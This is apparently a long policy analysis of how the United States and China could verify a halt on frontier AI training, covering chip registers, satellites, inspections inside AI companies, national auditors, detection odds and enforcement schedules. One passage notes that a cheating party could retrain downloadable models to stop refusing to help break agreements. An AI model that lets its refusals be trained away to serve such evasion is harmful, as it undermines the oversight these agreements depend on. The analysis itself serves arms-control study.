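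Requiring evidence before an inspection would protect the host from speculative searches and from another *Yinhe* incident. But the best evidence may be secret, and China has long opposed accusations based on spying. The agreement could instead accept a short list of signs that anyone can check, such as commercial thermal images or an importer's unexplained shortfall of chips. However, a small site might never produce such signs, and small sites are also the hardest for satellites to find.

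Neutral inspectors would reduce the risk of espionage, and both publics would find their conclusions harder to dismiss. Their pay would be low by the industry's standards. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. The gap matters less for work an electrician could do, such as counting racks and reading meters. Funding the institution may be a bigger worry. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States has not paid. Under the draft treaty, Washington and Beijing would supply the whole regular budget, so either could cripple the inspectors by withholding its share. Paying several years in advance would reduce that risk. Issuing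 visas before the halt starts would also help, since OPCW figures show that 51 of its 193 members had not even named an airport or other entry point for inspectors by May 2025.

Excluded zones would let an army keep all outsiders out of its most secret rooms, with meters on the power cables outside. A room capped at 100 kW could run about 70 H100s, which would need roughly 13 months to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would pass the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about six weeks, so the cap would have to be nearer 10 kW to keep a room below that limit for a year. Many military rooms need more than 10 kW for ordinary equipment.

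Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer automatic triggers, under which a computing anomaly would start an inspection. This addresses the political problem of one government having to accuse another. Automatic triggers work best at declared sites, which have sensors. Elsewhere the trigger would have to come from satellite images, electricity data or the chip register, and false alarms could be frequent. If the system watched 2,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged one per cent of them each year, the false alarms would use up the draft's whole quota of 20 inspections.

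| Compromise | How abuse would show | How obstruction would show |
|---|---|---|
| Annual quota | Requests cluster at missile bases with too little power for a large cluster | Visas and flights keep falling through |
| Evidence first | Repeated visits find nothing that resembles the evidence | The host disputes even images that anyone can buy |
| Neutral inspectors | They ask for details that the question doesn't require | The host rejects most of the names on the list or stops paying |
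| Excluded zones with outside meters | The accuser keeps demanding lower power caps | Zones multiply, or more heat comes out than the meters explain |
| Automatic triggers | Someone feeds the system false data about a rival's base | Data stop arriving from one region |

Detecting obstruction is of little use if there is no penalty for refusing an inspection. Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later over Western support for Ukraine, as Wasil and colleagues describe. A halt agreement could set a penalty in advance. For example, a government that kept inspectors out of a 14 MW hall would have to switch off 14 MW of chips at its declared sites until it let the inspectors in. A government that was cheating might gladly accept that trade, so the penalty should probably be several times the hall's capacity.

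## Inspectors inside AI companies

Chip counts and data-centre checks may never detect the research that a halt forbids. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 advances in training methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, estimated the computing behind each from the original papers. About half would have been possible with eight H100s. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could repeat them in under two hours.

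These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The median computing used for an advance has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend it would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and chip limits might then restrict more research. But researchers used more chips partly because they had more, and a team with few chips would look for ideas it could test with little computing.

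Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one idea, the transformer, cut the computing needed for a given capability about sevenfold. A similar discovery during a halt could shrink a covert project from 7,000 chips, which satellites could probably find, to 1,000, which they would probably miss.

### The proposal for whole-lab inspection

The most direct way to find out what researchers are doing is to put foreign inspectors in the building. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) calls this whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, question the staff, and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could see about as much as a company's head of information security but could not run or change anything.

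The two researchers, who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argue in roughly these steps:

1. AI companies already record most of what inspectors need. They log their experiments, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. AI systems could search all this and pass suspicious passages to people.
2. Inspectors could therefore check detailed rules, such as how long AI agents may work unattended or which subjects post-training may cover.
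3. Both governments have reason to agree, because a disaster caused by one country's AI would hurt the other.
4. Openness would cost little, because states can already steal most company secrets. They can bribe or coerce insiders, hack networks and tamper with hardware before it arrives.
5. Chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity data would reveal large projects elsewhere.
6. If a government refused access, the other could still slow its AI development through export controls or sabotage.

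Choussat and Khoja were writing about a slowdown, but the same access would also work for a halt. Its main attraction is that it needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart also conclude that physical access can often replace verification tools that don't exist yet. Inspectors might learn what idea someone is testing from a colleague's messages, but not from a power meter or network tap. The fifth step does not help with small-scale research, since a satellite couldn't detect a team with 16 chips.

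### Is a secret that can be stolen already lost?

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. If a secret is worth *V* to a rival who has a probability *p* of stealing it anyway, the owner loses about (1 − *p*)*V* by showing it to the rival's inspectors. That loss is a twentieth of the secret's value if *p* is 95 per cent, and half if *p* is 50 per cent.

Openness does little harm only if *p* is close to one for almost every secret that matters. Choussat and Khoja describe many ways to steal secrets but do not estimate how often they succeed. Their claim is most convincing for methods that dozens of people already know, because staff take those methods with them when they change jobs, and less convincing for a recent result that only one team understands.

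The rival also gains less from theft than from disclosure to inspectors. A thief may get an old or incomplete copy and can't question the engineers. An inspector could read about forty failed experiments and ask an engineer which of them led to the final design. A company can improve its security after a theft, but it could not lock out an inspector with a treaty right to be there.

### What inspectors would take home

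Inspecting entire labs would spread the methods for building more capable AI that a halt is meant to contain. Each government would learn the unpublished methods that the other country's companies already had. A covert team could use the more efficient methods to work with fewer chips, which would make its site harder to find.

However, if both governments knew the same methods, neither would have to fear that the other was saving a breakthrough for when the halt collapsed. Beijing might even welcome sharing as partial compensation for a halt that froze the American lead, so Washington would probably refuse.

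Some limits on access would reduce the damage, though inspectors would still remember useful ideas they saw. Model weights are not on Choussat and Khoja's list, and an agreement should keep them off it. Inspectors could read code in a room without phones and take out only notes that the host had checked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, and using AI-written summaries of material that is too sensitive to share directly.

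Vetting would not solve the problem either. It is normally meant to find people who secretly work for a foreign government, but a Chinese inspector would work for one openly. Even ordinary screening is under strain, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage*, an opinion piece about the thousands of foreign researchers in and around the US national laboratories. The host could reject former intelligence officers, but anyone expert enough to recognise a forbidden training method could also use it at home.

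Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. These work partly because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Under a halt that knowledge would stay current, so former inspectors might have to stay out of AI research until the halt ended. Few good researchers would accept that without generous pay.

### Companies with military customers

American AI companies serve classified customers, and Chinese laboratories work with the army. So each government would very probably refuse to let the other's nationals read the messages of staff who do military work.

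A company could move that work to a separate building with its own network and staff. But forbidden research could move there too. It would need only a few people and chips, so a cap on the size of the excluded area would not help much. A government could also take a laboratory's most advanced research into a classified programme, and inspectors who kept reading the company's messages might then find nothing wrong.

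American and Russian inspectors once counted warheads on each other's military bases, as Choussat and Khoja point out, but the inspectors never examined a warhead's design. Inspecting a whole AI lab would be closer to letting them read the designers' notes. The more realistic version would cover only civilian research, with the excluded areas declared in advance, but it would not address Washington's main fear about military laboratories.

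### What the logs would miss

Companies keep these logs for their own purposes, such as tracking computing use and producing training data, and they control what goes into them. In a covert state programme, the company itself would be cheating. It could give the researchers a second chat system or hide some records from the inspectors, and the researchers could also talk in person.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They are writing about independent private auditors, and treaty inspectors might have stronger rights. Still, their judgement is hard to reconcile with Choussat and Khoja's view that human inspectors could robustly verify limits on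 research today.

Inspectors would have better evidence where AI agents do the research, because agents leave a written record of their work. These records matter more now than in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. That judgement is out of date, and a halt leaves existing models running, so inspectors would have to check what companies ask their strongest models to do, as well as whether they train new ones. The drafters expect checking how models are used to be much harder than detecting training.

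Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. This would help little with models that anyone can download, because a cheating party could train them to stop refusing.

### National auditors

Each government could instead have its own auditors inspect its companies and then exchange the findings. This would keep foreigners away from the code. The United States will soon have a starting point for such inspections.

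Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement a White House accord from September, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

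The auditors' task would have to change for a halt. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the auditors will "monitor model safety". An auditor could do that well without ever asking whether a team was working on a forbidden training method. Nvidia's participation could be especially useful, because the draft treaty also restricts research on better AI chips.

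Beijing would have two further objections. The first is that companies will hire the auditors who judge them. To address this, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a supervisory body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The second is that the Director of National Intelligence chairs the government task force behind the deadlines. Chinese officials would be unlikely to treat findings that came through that office as neutral, so another agency would have to handle the exchange.

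Chinese companies do not appear to have made a matching public promise to hire outside auditors, and the China AI Safety and Development Association does not test models itself. The closest Chinese equivalent is probably inspection by the state. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to regulators on request, but the rules do not cover systems that a company has not offered to the Chinese public, which excludes internal research. China could presumably extend the rules quickly, but the United States would then depend on Chinese officials to report violations that their own government might have ordered.

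Chinese laboratories receive foreign visitors. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes nine days of conversations that American and British experts had with staff at companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud. The writer warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. An inspector would need to be able to choose whom to meet and to return at short notice.

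To make the audit findings they exchange more believable, each government could pick a few of the other's audits at random and send people to repeat them alongside the original auditors. That would expose a few teams' work instead of a whole company's. It would probably catch a company deceiving its own government, but a cheating government could evade it by briefing both the company and the auditors.

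### Neutral inspectors, interviews and declarations

Inspectors from third countries would ease the fear that Washington or Beijing was using inspections to spy. But they would learn the companies' methods, and their own countries might want to use what they learned. If the next competitor is a couple of years behind the United States and China, a few well-informed inspectors could narrow that gap.

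Interviews reveal less because inspectors hear only the answers to their questions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would be manageable, at about 20 interviews each working day. The draft treaty lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Chinese researchers are unlikely to admit any wrongdoing in front of an official, and American researchers might want a lawyer present.

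The draft would also require tracking where researchers work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. A lack of papers would be normal during a halt, but it would still look odd if thirty leading researchers left their companies for an institute that nobody could describe. Governments could make such moves less likely by funding other work for researchers, as an international centre in Moscow did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

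Whistleblowers could report what interviewees won't say in front of an official. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports, protect informants' families and treat retaliation as a breach of the treaty. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. That seems too hopeful for small teams, because if each insider has a one-in-200 chance of talking in a given year, as assumed earlier, a team of five has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of being exposed that year.

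Staff declarations are the least intrusive option. Each researcher would sign a yearly statement of what they had worked on, and interviewers could compare the statements of people on the same team. A false declaration would also give a potential whistleblower something specific to report. But a government that ordered secret research could also order staff to sign false declarations.

| Form | Evidence about small-scale research | What it would miss |
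|---|---|---|
| Whole-lab inspection | Messages, code and experiments, including failed ones | Conversations, hidden records and excluded military work |
| National auditors | Confidential company records, seen at second hand | Cheating that the government ordered |
| Neutral inspectorate | Whatever access both governments allow | The same gaps, probably with fewer experts to notice them |
| Interviews and job tracking | Inconsistent stories and unexplained moves | Coached staff and little-known researchers |
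| Protected whistleblowing | Inside knowledge, perhaps with documents | Small, loyal or frightened teams |
| Staff declarations | A signed account to check against others | Anything that everyone agrees to hide |

Under the draft, inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done restricted research. Inspectors would need access to the training code but not to anyone's messages. These checks would catch a careless company more easily than a covert team, which would keep its discovery away from monitored sites. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice most large research efforts, but they concede that a different approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

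## Putting together a package both could accept

No combination of measures can guarantee that neither country ever trains a forbidden model, so whoever designs the package has to decide how much assurance is enough.

### Certainty or timely detection

A government that insists on certainty that no breach occurs is in practice refusing a halt, because no realistic count or search could provide that certainty. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to find every hidden group of 80 H100s within a year.

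American negotiators accepted less than perfect verification in nuclear treaties. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Wagman (2026) argues similarly in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that each side needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained, but doesn't need to trust it.

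Under a halt, detecting a breach and responding to it must together take less time than a covert programme needs to gain something important. The two governments would therefore need to set a danger level as well as a legal limit. Suppose they set the danger level at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit. The last column below assumes that the covert team's methods improve threefold a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and that the team can use each improvement immediately.

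| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^26 FLOP with fixed methods | Time to an equivalent model with improving methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 1 month |

On these figures, adequate verification would have to find a programme with 10,000 chips within about four months, leaving three months to respond, and one with 1,000 chips within about a year. It would have to find a site with 100,000 chips before the site opened, and satellites could probably do this during construction.

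The weak point is the danger level, because nobody knows where it lies. A team that starts from an existing frontier model might need much less computing than one starting from scratch. If the level were 10^25 operations, a site with 1,000 chips would reach it in seven months.

### Combined detection odds

Wasil and colleagues compare verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, with each method covering holes in the others. How well this works depends on whether the methods have the same weaknesses.

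Suppose a chip register has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a covert programme in a given year, audits of chip owners have a 40 per cent chance, and monitoring at declared data centres has a 30 per cent chance. If the three methods fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes the programme that year is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7), or 79 per cent.

But all three start from chips that somebody has recorded. A programme supplied by an undeclared packaging plant could escape all of them. If *q* is the share of possible programmes that every method misses for this reason, and the methods are independent for the rest, the combined chance is

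(1 − *q*) × [1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ/(1 − *q*))],

where *p*ᵢ is each method's overall chance of success.

| Programmes with a supply that defeats all three methods | Combined chance of detection in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |

If half of all possible programmes had such a supply, the three methods together would do no better than the register alone. A fourth method that relied on the same records would add nothing. Insiders or satellites, which don't depend on the records, would raise the total to 60 per cent even with only a 20 per cent chance of success.

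Yearly odds of detection also make the package look stronger than it is when time is short. If the chance of detection is constant through the year, 79 per cent a year is only about 41 per cent over four months, and 50 per cent a year is about 21 per cent. These lower odds might still deter a government that would lose more from exposure than it could gain from cheating.

### The measures side by side

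In the table, "D" marks an objection documented in a government's laws, treaty record or official statements, usually about a comparable measure in another field. "I" marks an objection inferred from a government's interests. All the suggested changes are inferred, because neither government has said what would satisfy it.

| Measure | Detects | Exposes | Likely US objection | Likely Chinese objection | Change that might meet them | Readiness in 2026 |
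|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and register | Unlisted or misplaced chips | Sites and owners | Lists military sites (D) | Reveals smuggled chips (I) | Amnesty, and hashed entries for military sites | Ready once laws pass |
| Satellites and other national technical means | Sites above about 10 MW | Buildings and power use | Sharing the evidence reveals sources (D) | Favours the country with better satellites (D) | Commercial images as shared evidence | In use |
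| Seals and meters on switched-off clusters | Restarted chips | Number and location of chips | Cost to companies (I) | Visits near military users (I) | Compensation and few visits | Ready |
| Counts at packaging plants | Undeclared output from listed plants | Output of each model | Company secrets (D) | Clues to yield (I) | Count packages and memory, not wafers | Tested on missiles, not chips |
| Jointly built taps and meters | Forbidden work at declared sites | Traffic and power patterns | Hidden Chinese components (I) | American control (D) | Joint assembly and random draws | Small pilots |
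| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location or use | Possible control of the chip | Chinese influence over updates (I) | Backdoors (D) | Leave them out at first | Location checks shown, the rest years away |
| Sealed clusters and cryptographic proofs | False records of declared work | Pass or fail, plus small leaks | Theft of model weights (I) | Exposure of military work (I) | Fixed questions, and a trusted cluster for each side | No complete system |
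| Managed access to undeclared sites | A suspected cluster | Layout and purpose of a building | President's right to refuse (D) | Abuse of inspections (D) | Annual quota and neutral inspectors | Rules exist, little practice |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret teams | What staff know | Employees' legal rights (I) | Use of spies' reports (D) | A joint reporting office | Ready, effect unknown |
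| Inspectors inside companies | Forbidden research | Unpublished methods | Trade secrets and warrants (D) | Exposure of work for the army (I) | National auditors, with some audits repeated jointly | Possible, but weak against deception |

Engineers can help address China's objection to American-controlled hardware. Both governments are also on record as objecting to managed access, and only a political decision can settle those objections.

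### How the published designs differ

| | Scher and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Shih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they would check | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Computing in data centres, small ones included | Thousands of chips used for months | Concrete claims drawn from shared safety goals |
| Main methods | Chip tracking, monitored sites and inspectors | Narrow-purpose devices and a jointly verified data centre | Six layers: on-chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification |
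| Secret sites | More automation and less access | Checks designed to protect military secrets | Confidential analysis of models, data and code | Further work with public authorities |
| Readiness | Inspectors and power-off now, better devices later | Several years of serious effort | Personnel layers first, devices after more research | Varies by mechanism |

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The drafters of the treaty can still call it technically sufficient because, if its technical body can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Harack and colleagues want to let chips run under detailed rules, which is harder to check than whether they are off.

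The treaty is also the only one of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared that would move chips into monitored facilities. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits fall, but found that the proposals give more attention to chips already under monitoring. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

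Beijing would find it especially hard to accept the treaty clause that requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered, because Washington would get China's chip register and could use it to enforce export controls. The joint office suggested earlier for handling an amnesty would need an exception to this clause.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent" and argue that any one of them, fully built, could verify compliance alone. Their claim of independence is most convincing at declared sites. Taps, sensors and on-chip features all have to be attached to chips that someone knows about, so a hidden supply of chips could defeat all three. That would leave whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which a small, loyal team could weaken all at once.

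The paper by Shih and colleagues is the best evidence of what experts in both countries might accept. Its three approaches presumably correspond to checks by people, cryptographic evidence, and monitoring built into hardware or data centres. Neither government has endorsed these approaches.

A package can borrow from all four. Chips stay off unless inspectors can check them, jointly built devices gradually allow more chips to run, and designers test each new measure for shared weaknesses. The two countries would use joint research of the kind Shih and colleagues recommend to decide when a device is ready.

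### A minimal package

Both governments would declare their chips, switch off the clusters built to train frontier models, and agree not to interfere with each other's satellites. Inspectors would visit only to fit and check seals and meters.

Washington would learn that China's largest known training clusters were idle and could use satellites to check for new ones. Beijing would learn the same about a much larger number of American clusters, without having to let anyone into an undeclared military site. China already requires companies to register and test models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and verification could build on that system, although the rules don't cover internal research.

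The United States would have to stop using its most expensive clusters, and China would lose its chance to catch up by training. Washington would probably refuse as long as the president wants to preserve an American lead, although voters might be more willing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Beijing would probably refuse to list smuggled chips without an amnesty.

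The minimal package would probably expose a hidden site with 100,000 chips. It might miss one with 10,000 and would very likely miss one with 1,000. It also leaves the data centres that serve customers almost unchecked. It could therefore support a halt for a few months while the two sides installed better checks, but not for years.

### A middle package

The middle package adds counts at packaging plants, jointly built taps and meters, and a yearly quota of visits to undeclared sites under managed access. Neutral inspectors would make those visits, and requests would not need a vote.

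The United States would mainly gain a reliable count of Huawei's output and a way to resolve suspicions about a particular building. It would have to give up most of the president's power to refuse an inspection, and Congress would have to change the law so that inspectors could enter in time. China would mainly gain monitoring equipment that the United States doesn't control and a cap on American accusations, but it would have to disclose production figures and accept some visits to military sites.

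TSMC's factories in Taiwan need a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international body could count chips there in the same way, without sending Chinese officials to the island.

Disagreement over the inspection quota could prevent a deal. In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*, only the number of annual on-site inspections separated the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. They never agreed, and that summer's treaty left underground tests legal because they were hard to detect without inspections. If Washington and Beijing can't agree on a quota, they could likewise raise the training limit to a level they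 can check with fewer visits.

Permitting inference could also help a developer train in secret. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, which is ordinary inference, and training then strengthens whatever worked. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a developer could run the attempts on 95 per cent of its chips, under full monitoring, and secretly train on the other 5 per cent. A company with 100,000 declared chips would need only about 5,000 hidden ones, which satellites could miss. Inspectors would therefore have to check who is using a model and why, and question any company that sends large amounts of work to its own models.

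Both governments would probably still refuse to open their most secret military rooms, and China would resist any request based on spies' reports. Even so, this is the only one of the three packages that might meet the standard and win acceptance. That judgement is an inference, and it assumes that both leaders already want a halt and that the package can find clusters of around 1,000 chips. Finding them depends on a good chip count and some luck with informants.

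### A full package

The full package would let inspectors go anywhere and work inside AI companies. No other package offers direct evidence about small-scale research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 verification mechanisms, covering covert projects, high-risk organisations, declared chips and the spread of AI technology to others, and ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks.

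Each side would gain far more assurance about the other's laboratories. In return, American companies would expose methods worth billions of dollars, and China would expose the ties between its laboratories and its army. Both governments would almost certainly refuse access to military sites, and American companies would go to court.

Even friendlier parties have struggled to agree on less intrusive checks. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models. It is hard to imagine either company giving Chinese officials its unpublished research, though a serious AI disaster might change that. Until then, negotiators could add staff declarations and national auditors to the middle package, which would give them some evidence about research with much less intrusion.

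### What reciprocity requires

Giving both countries the same inspection rights doesn't make the bargain equal. If the United States has seven times China's computing power and each switches off half, the ratio remains seven to one. To leave both with the same amount running, the United States would have to switch off 86 per cent of its computing power and China none. If the United States switched off 70 per cent and China 30 per cent, the ratio would fall to three to one.

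Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to threaten trade restrictions that would slow Chinese AI if Beijing refuses a mutual deal. Such threats might bring Beijing into talks, but they would also reinforce its suspicion that verification serves export controls. A switch-off on terms that favor China, or limited relief from export controls, would give Beijing a reason to stay.

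Exemptions from inspection, unlike switch-offs, do have to be equal.

### The order of steps

The two governments should begin by switching off clusters and leave the most revealing checks until last, because an owner can restart a cluster but cannot take back what an inspector has learned about a training method.

1. **Before signing.** Engineers test devices together, and both governments pass the laws and issue the visas that inspectors need. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.
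2. **On the first day.** Frontier training stops. The governments exchange hashes of their lists of chips and models at the same moment, so neither can shorten its list after reading the other's. Owners then switch off the training clusters.
3. **In the first weeks.** Inspectors install cameras at packaging plants. If one per cent of Huawei's 2026 output went missing, each month of delay would add about 730 H100-equivalents to a hidden stock.
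4. **Over the following months.** Owners register smaller and smaller clusters, and visits under the quota begin.
5. **When the devices work.** More chips return to service, first for inference and later for approved training.

The draft treaty's timetable for registration needs correcting, because its main text conflicts with an appendix that is more realistic. The main text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The appendix allows one day for clusters of 10,000 or more, ten days for 1,000 and 100 days for 100, but under its schedule the 16-chip clusters would take until the second year.

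Experts disagree about the last step. AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would verify inference first and training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that inference checks are useful but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them. Training checks are harder to build, but they would let some useful training continue. It makes sense to start with inference checks, because a halt needs them sooner, and to fund research on both kinds.

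There is also a case for the United States limiting its own AI development before any agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American limits would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. Domestic limits would also give American regulators practice. But Washington would be giving away a concession it could have traded, and few politicians would want to defend that.

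### When a request is refused or a count does not match

The draft treaty gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. After that, the treaty's Executive Council can order more monitoring, make a country surrender chips or call for sanctions. But each government could veto its own punishment, just as it could veto an inspection, so the consequences need to be automatic.

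Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure and presuming that it hides a real violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do. A single mismatch in a count calls for more patience and should start an investigation rather than a crisis. Suppose American analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that China has a covert programme. If a mismatch would appear in 80 per cent of cases with a programme and 10 per cent of cases without one, a mismatch raises the chance to about 47 per cent. A second, independent warning with the same accuracy raises it to about 88 per cent.

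A schedule for 3,000 missing H100-equivalents might look like this. Only the first two deadlines come from the draft.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 36 hours | The host acknowledges the mismatch and preserves its records |
| Day 5 | It explains the shortfall by owner and shipment |
| Day 14 | Joint teams recount the chips at the owners concerned |
| Day 15 | If the gap remains, the host switches off 9,000 declared chips |
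| Day 30 | Inspectors visit the likeliest hiding places under the quota |
| Day 60 | If the host has refused a visit or can't explain the gap, it switches off more chips and the other side may give notice to leave |

The missing chips could pass 10^24 FLOP in ten days, long before the schedule ended. They would need about 15 months to match a 10^26 FLOP run, even as methods improved, so the schedule meets the standard of timely detection if the chips went missing recently.

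The governments would also need a forum for talks while the deadlines were running. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a group with technical, industry and cybersecurity officials that would consult after an incident and review what happened. The proposal borrows its format from the talks in which American and Chinese military officers discuss encounters at sea. The incident channel agreed in September could grow into something similar. But talks should never pause the deadlines, because a government could then delay an inspection by agreeing to another meeting.

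The draft's rules for leaving need the most work. A country must give twelve months' notice, during which its large chip clusters must be removed or disabled. A covert programme with 10,000 chips could reach the danger level in seven months, so a government that had caught its rival cheating would have to keep its own clusters off while the rival finished. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept that. Shortening the notice to perhaps two months after an unresolved refusal would be safer for the side that had complied, but it would also make it easier for either government to use a minor dispute as an excuse to leave.
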